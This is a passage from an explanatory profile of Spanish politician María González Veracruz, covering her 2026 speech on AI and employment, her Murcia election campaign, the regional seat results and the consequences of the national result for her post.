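She gave her main AI speech of the election period on 23 October at the Murcia headquarters of UGT, one of Spain's two largest trade unions, which has historic ties to the PSOE. The union's public services branch had invited her to speak on digitalisation and AI as an opportunity to modernise Spain. The only detailed account is the union's own press release, UGT Región de Murcia's *María González Veracruz* (2026).

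She called AI's effect on employment one of the great challenges for the labour market and said that addressing and regulating it was a priority. Her answer was mostly the government's existing labour policy. She credited its labour reform with giving workers stability and security, and said this had to come with better conditions and more opportunities in "the new technological era". She also wanted to link AI to social activism.

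She cited Quantix, the region's state-backed chip company, as an example of new technology creating good jobs. Paqui Sánchez Salmerón, the union's regional leader, thanked her for backing high-technology plants in a region with very low wages.

At UGT she put workers' protection first, whereas in her March interview she had pointed to training and job growth. But the union's release does not mention any new rules, for example on dismissals or the use of AI to manage staff. A higher minimum wage helps people in work but does little for someone whose job AI has replaced.

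It was also effectively a campaign speech. UGT introduced her as secretary of state, but she spoke for "the Government of Spain and the Socialist Party" and contrasted their wage policy with the right's "chainsaw" model of cuts. Antonio Martínez Peñaranda, who leads the union's public services branch, used the event to promote a general strike that the main unions and a tenants' union had called for 11 November. He also defended the government's record on pensions and public services.

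### The campaign

The rest of her campaign dealt little with AI and focused on housing, women's rights, wages and public services. On 14 November she said the election would decide whether the next government sided with the people or with "vulture funds", the Spanish left's name for investors who buy up housing and distressed debt (murcia.com's *González Veracruz: "El 29N decidimos de qué lado estará el próximo Gobierno"* (2026)). On 20 November she urged women not to leave the future of their rights to the PP and Vox (*González Veracruz llama a las mujeres* (2026)), and she repeated the appeal on 23 November (*González Veracruz: "Este domingo hay que votar"* (2026)). All three articles were probably party statements that the local site republished.

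The region's professional association of journalists organised a debate between the heads of the lists. The PSRM declared her the winner in a press release, *PSOE: "María González Veracruz gana el debate"* (2026), which is no evidence of who won but does set out her case:

- **Work:** The region had passed 700,000 registered workers for the first time in June, and the monthly minimum wage had risen from €736 to €1,221 since 2018. That is an increase of 66 per cent before inflation.
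- **Pensions:** They should keep rising with prices every January, and a supplement should go on narrowing the gap between men's and women's pensions.
- **Health:** Nearly 7,000 people in the region had been waiting more than five months for surgery, despite record funding from Madrid. She wanted public healthcare to include free dentists and psychologists.
- **Housing:** On 2 October the PP, Vox and the Catalan party Junts had voted down decrees that included interest-free loans of up to €50,000 towards the deposit on a first home.

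On jobs, González Veracruz cited Quantix's chips, from her own field, and renewable hydrogen in Cartagena as examples of the skilled work that could change the region's economy.

She attacked the PP's regional government most sharply for rejecting a new funding model that, by her figures, would have given the region about €1,188 million more in 2027, as well as the cancellation of €3,318 million of its debt. She compared this to turning down an offer to pay off your mortgage. The comparison is a little too simple, because the region would also have had to accept new rules for sharing out tax revenue, which it had reason to care about. Still, the extra funding was more than a fifth of the €5,363 million the region was receiving that year through the existing system, so it was fair to demand an explanation.

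Four days before the vote, elDiario.es published an interview by Elisa Reche (2026) in which González Veracruz talked about the money again. She also said she would again call Sánchez "hermoso" (handsome). The headline was her claim that the region's tenth seat would go to either the PSOE or Vox.

A poll by CEMOP, the region's public opinion centre, gave her claim some support. Two days earlier, it had put the same two parties in contention for the tenth seat, according to *El CIS murciano da la victoria al PP en las elecciones generales* (Almagro, 2026). It also predicted that neither Podemos nor the left-wing Frente Amplio would win a seat in Murcia. This forecast was useful to González Veracruz because she could tell left-wing voters that only a vote for the PSOE could stop Vox.

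### The result in Murcia

Both parties finished with three seats. The PP won four, according to the Totana town council's election-night statement, *La jornada electoral se desarrolla con absoluta normalidad* (2026). González Veracruz headed the PSOE's list and so won the first of its three seats.

| Party | Votes in 2023 | Votes in 2026 | Seats in 2023 | Seats in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 307,972 | about 352,500 | 4 | 4 |
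| PSOE | 189,210 | over 228,270 | 3 | 3 |
| Vox | 163,124 | about 211,500 to 228,300 | 2 | 3 |

The PP's total is derived from its gain of 44,533 votes. El Español's *Miras "consolida su hegemonía" en Murcia como cuarto bastión electoral del PP* (2026) reported that gain and the party's 40.3 per cent share. The PSOE's total comes from Lucas, who thanked its voters that night in El Español's *Lucas da las "gracias" a las "más de 228.270 personas"* (2026).

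The range for Vox is calculated from the seats. Under the D'Hondt method, the PP's fifth candidate had about 70,500 votes (the party's total divided by five) and did not win a seat. Vox's third candidate did, so a third of Vox's vote must have been higher than that. Vox finished behind the PSOE, so the PSOE's vote is the upper limit.

The PSOE stayed in second place by fewer than about 16,800 votes. It gained about 39,000 votes on 2023, a rise of 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the PP. Vox gained more votes than either, at least 48,000. The seat it added was in effect the one Sumar won in 2023 and Frente Amplio failed to hold, as Reche (2026) reported in *El PSOE resiste como segunda fuerza en la Región de Murcia*.

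González Veracruz's claim about the tenth seat was half right. Vox's third candidate took it, but the PSOE was at least 54,000 votes short of a fourth seat. The PSOE's third seat was the ninth of the ten this time. The party would have had to lose about 16,800 votes before the PP's fifth candidate overtook its third, compared with about 4,400 in 2023. These election-night figures exclude ballots from voters abroad, which Spain adds several days later.

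Her contribution to the PSOE's gain is harder to measure. According to Reche (2026), in *La participación en la Región de Murcia sube tres puntos*, the electoral roll had grown by almost 4 per cent to 1,142,911 people, and turnout also rose. In Totana, for example, it rose by ten points to nearly 75 per cent. Some of Sumar's former voters probably also moved to the PSOE, as she had asked them to, but the totals cannot show how many.

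The left as a whole fell from four of Murcia's ten seats to three. The PP came first in 40 of the region's 45 municipalities and the PSOE in the other five. Ismael Crespo, a professor of political science, told El Español that the left in Murcia was "licuada" (liquefied), but noted that Vox had not come first anywhere. Lucas promised to keep defending the rights that had been won. González Veracruz appeared beside him at the party's headquarters.

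### What the national result means for her post

The PSOE lost power nationally. With 83 per cent of the vote counted, the PP and Vox together had 186 seats, ten more than a majority required, according to elDiario.es' *Resultados elecciones generales en España 2026* (2026). Diario de León (2026) reported the next morning that the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, had won but would need the support of Vox's 52 deputies to govern.

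The election does not remove González Veracruz at once, because under the constitution the outgoing government stays on as a caretaker until a new one takes office. The new Congress must meet within 25 days of the election, so by 24 December. The king then proposes a candidate for prime minister, who needs an absolute majority in a first vote or more votes for than against in a second. The PP and Vox have enough seats to win either vote, but they first have to agree on terms.

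In the meantime, her department can do little new work. A caretaker government handles routine business and cannot send bills to parliament, so it cannot restart the AI governance bill, which almost certainly lapsed when parliament dissolved in October. AESIA can keep answering enquiries and publishing guidance, but its power to fine companies will depend on the next government.

A Feijóo government would almost certainly replace her, because ministers choose their own secretaries of state. She would also lose the presidency of AESIA, which goes with the post. The new government could merge her department with another or move it to a different ministry, as the Socialists did with digital policy in 2023.

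In early December 2026, González Veracruz was a deputy-elect for Murcia and, unless the government had dismissed her in the preceding weeks, still secretary of state. Once Feijóo takes office, she can expect to be an opposition deputy again, as she was for most of her earlier years in Congress.
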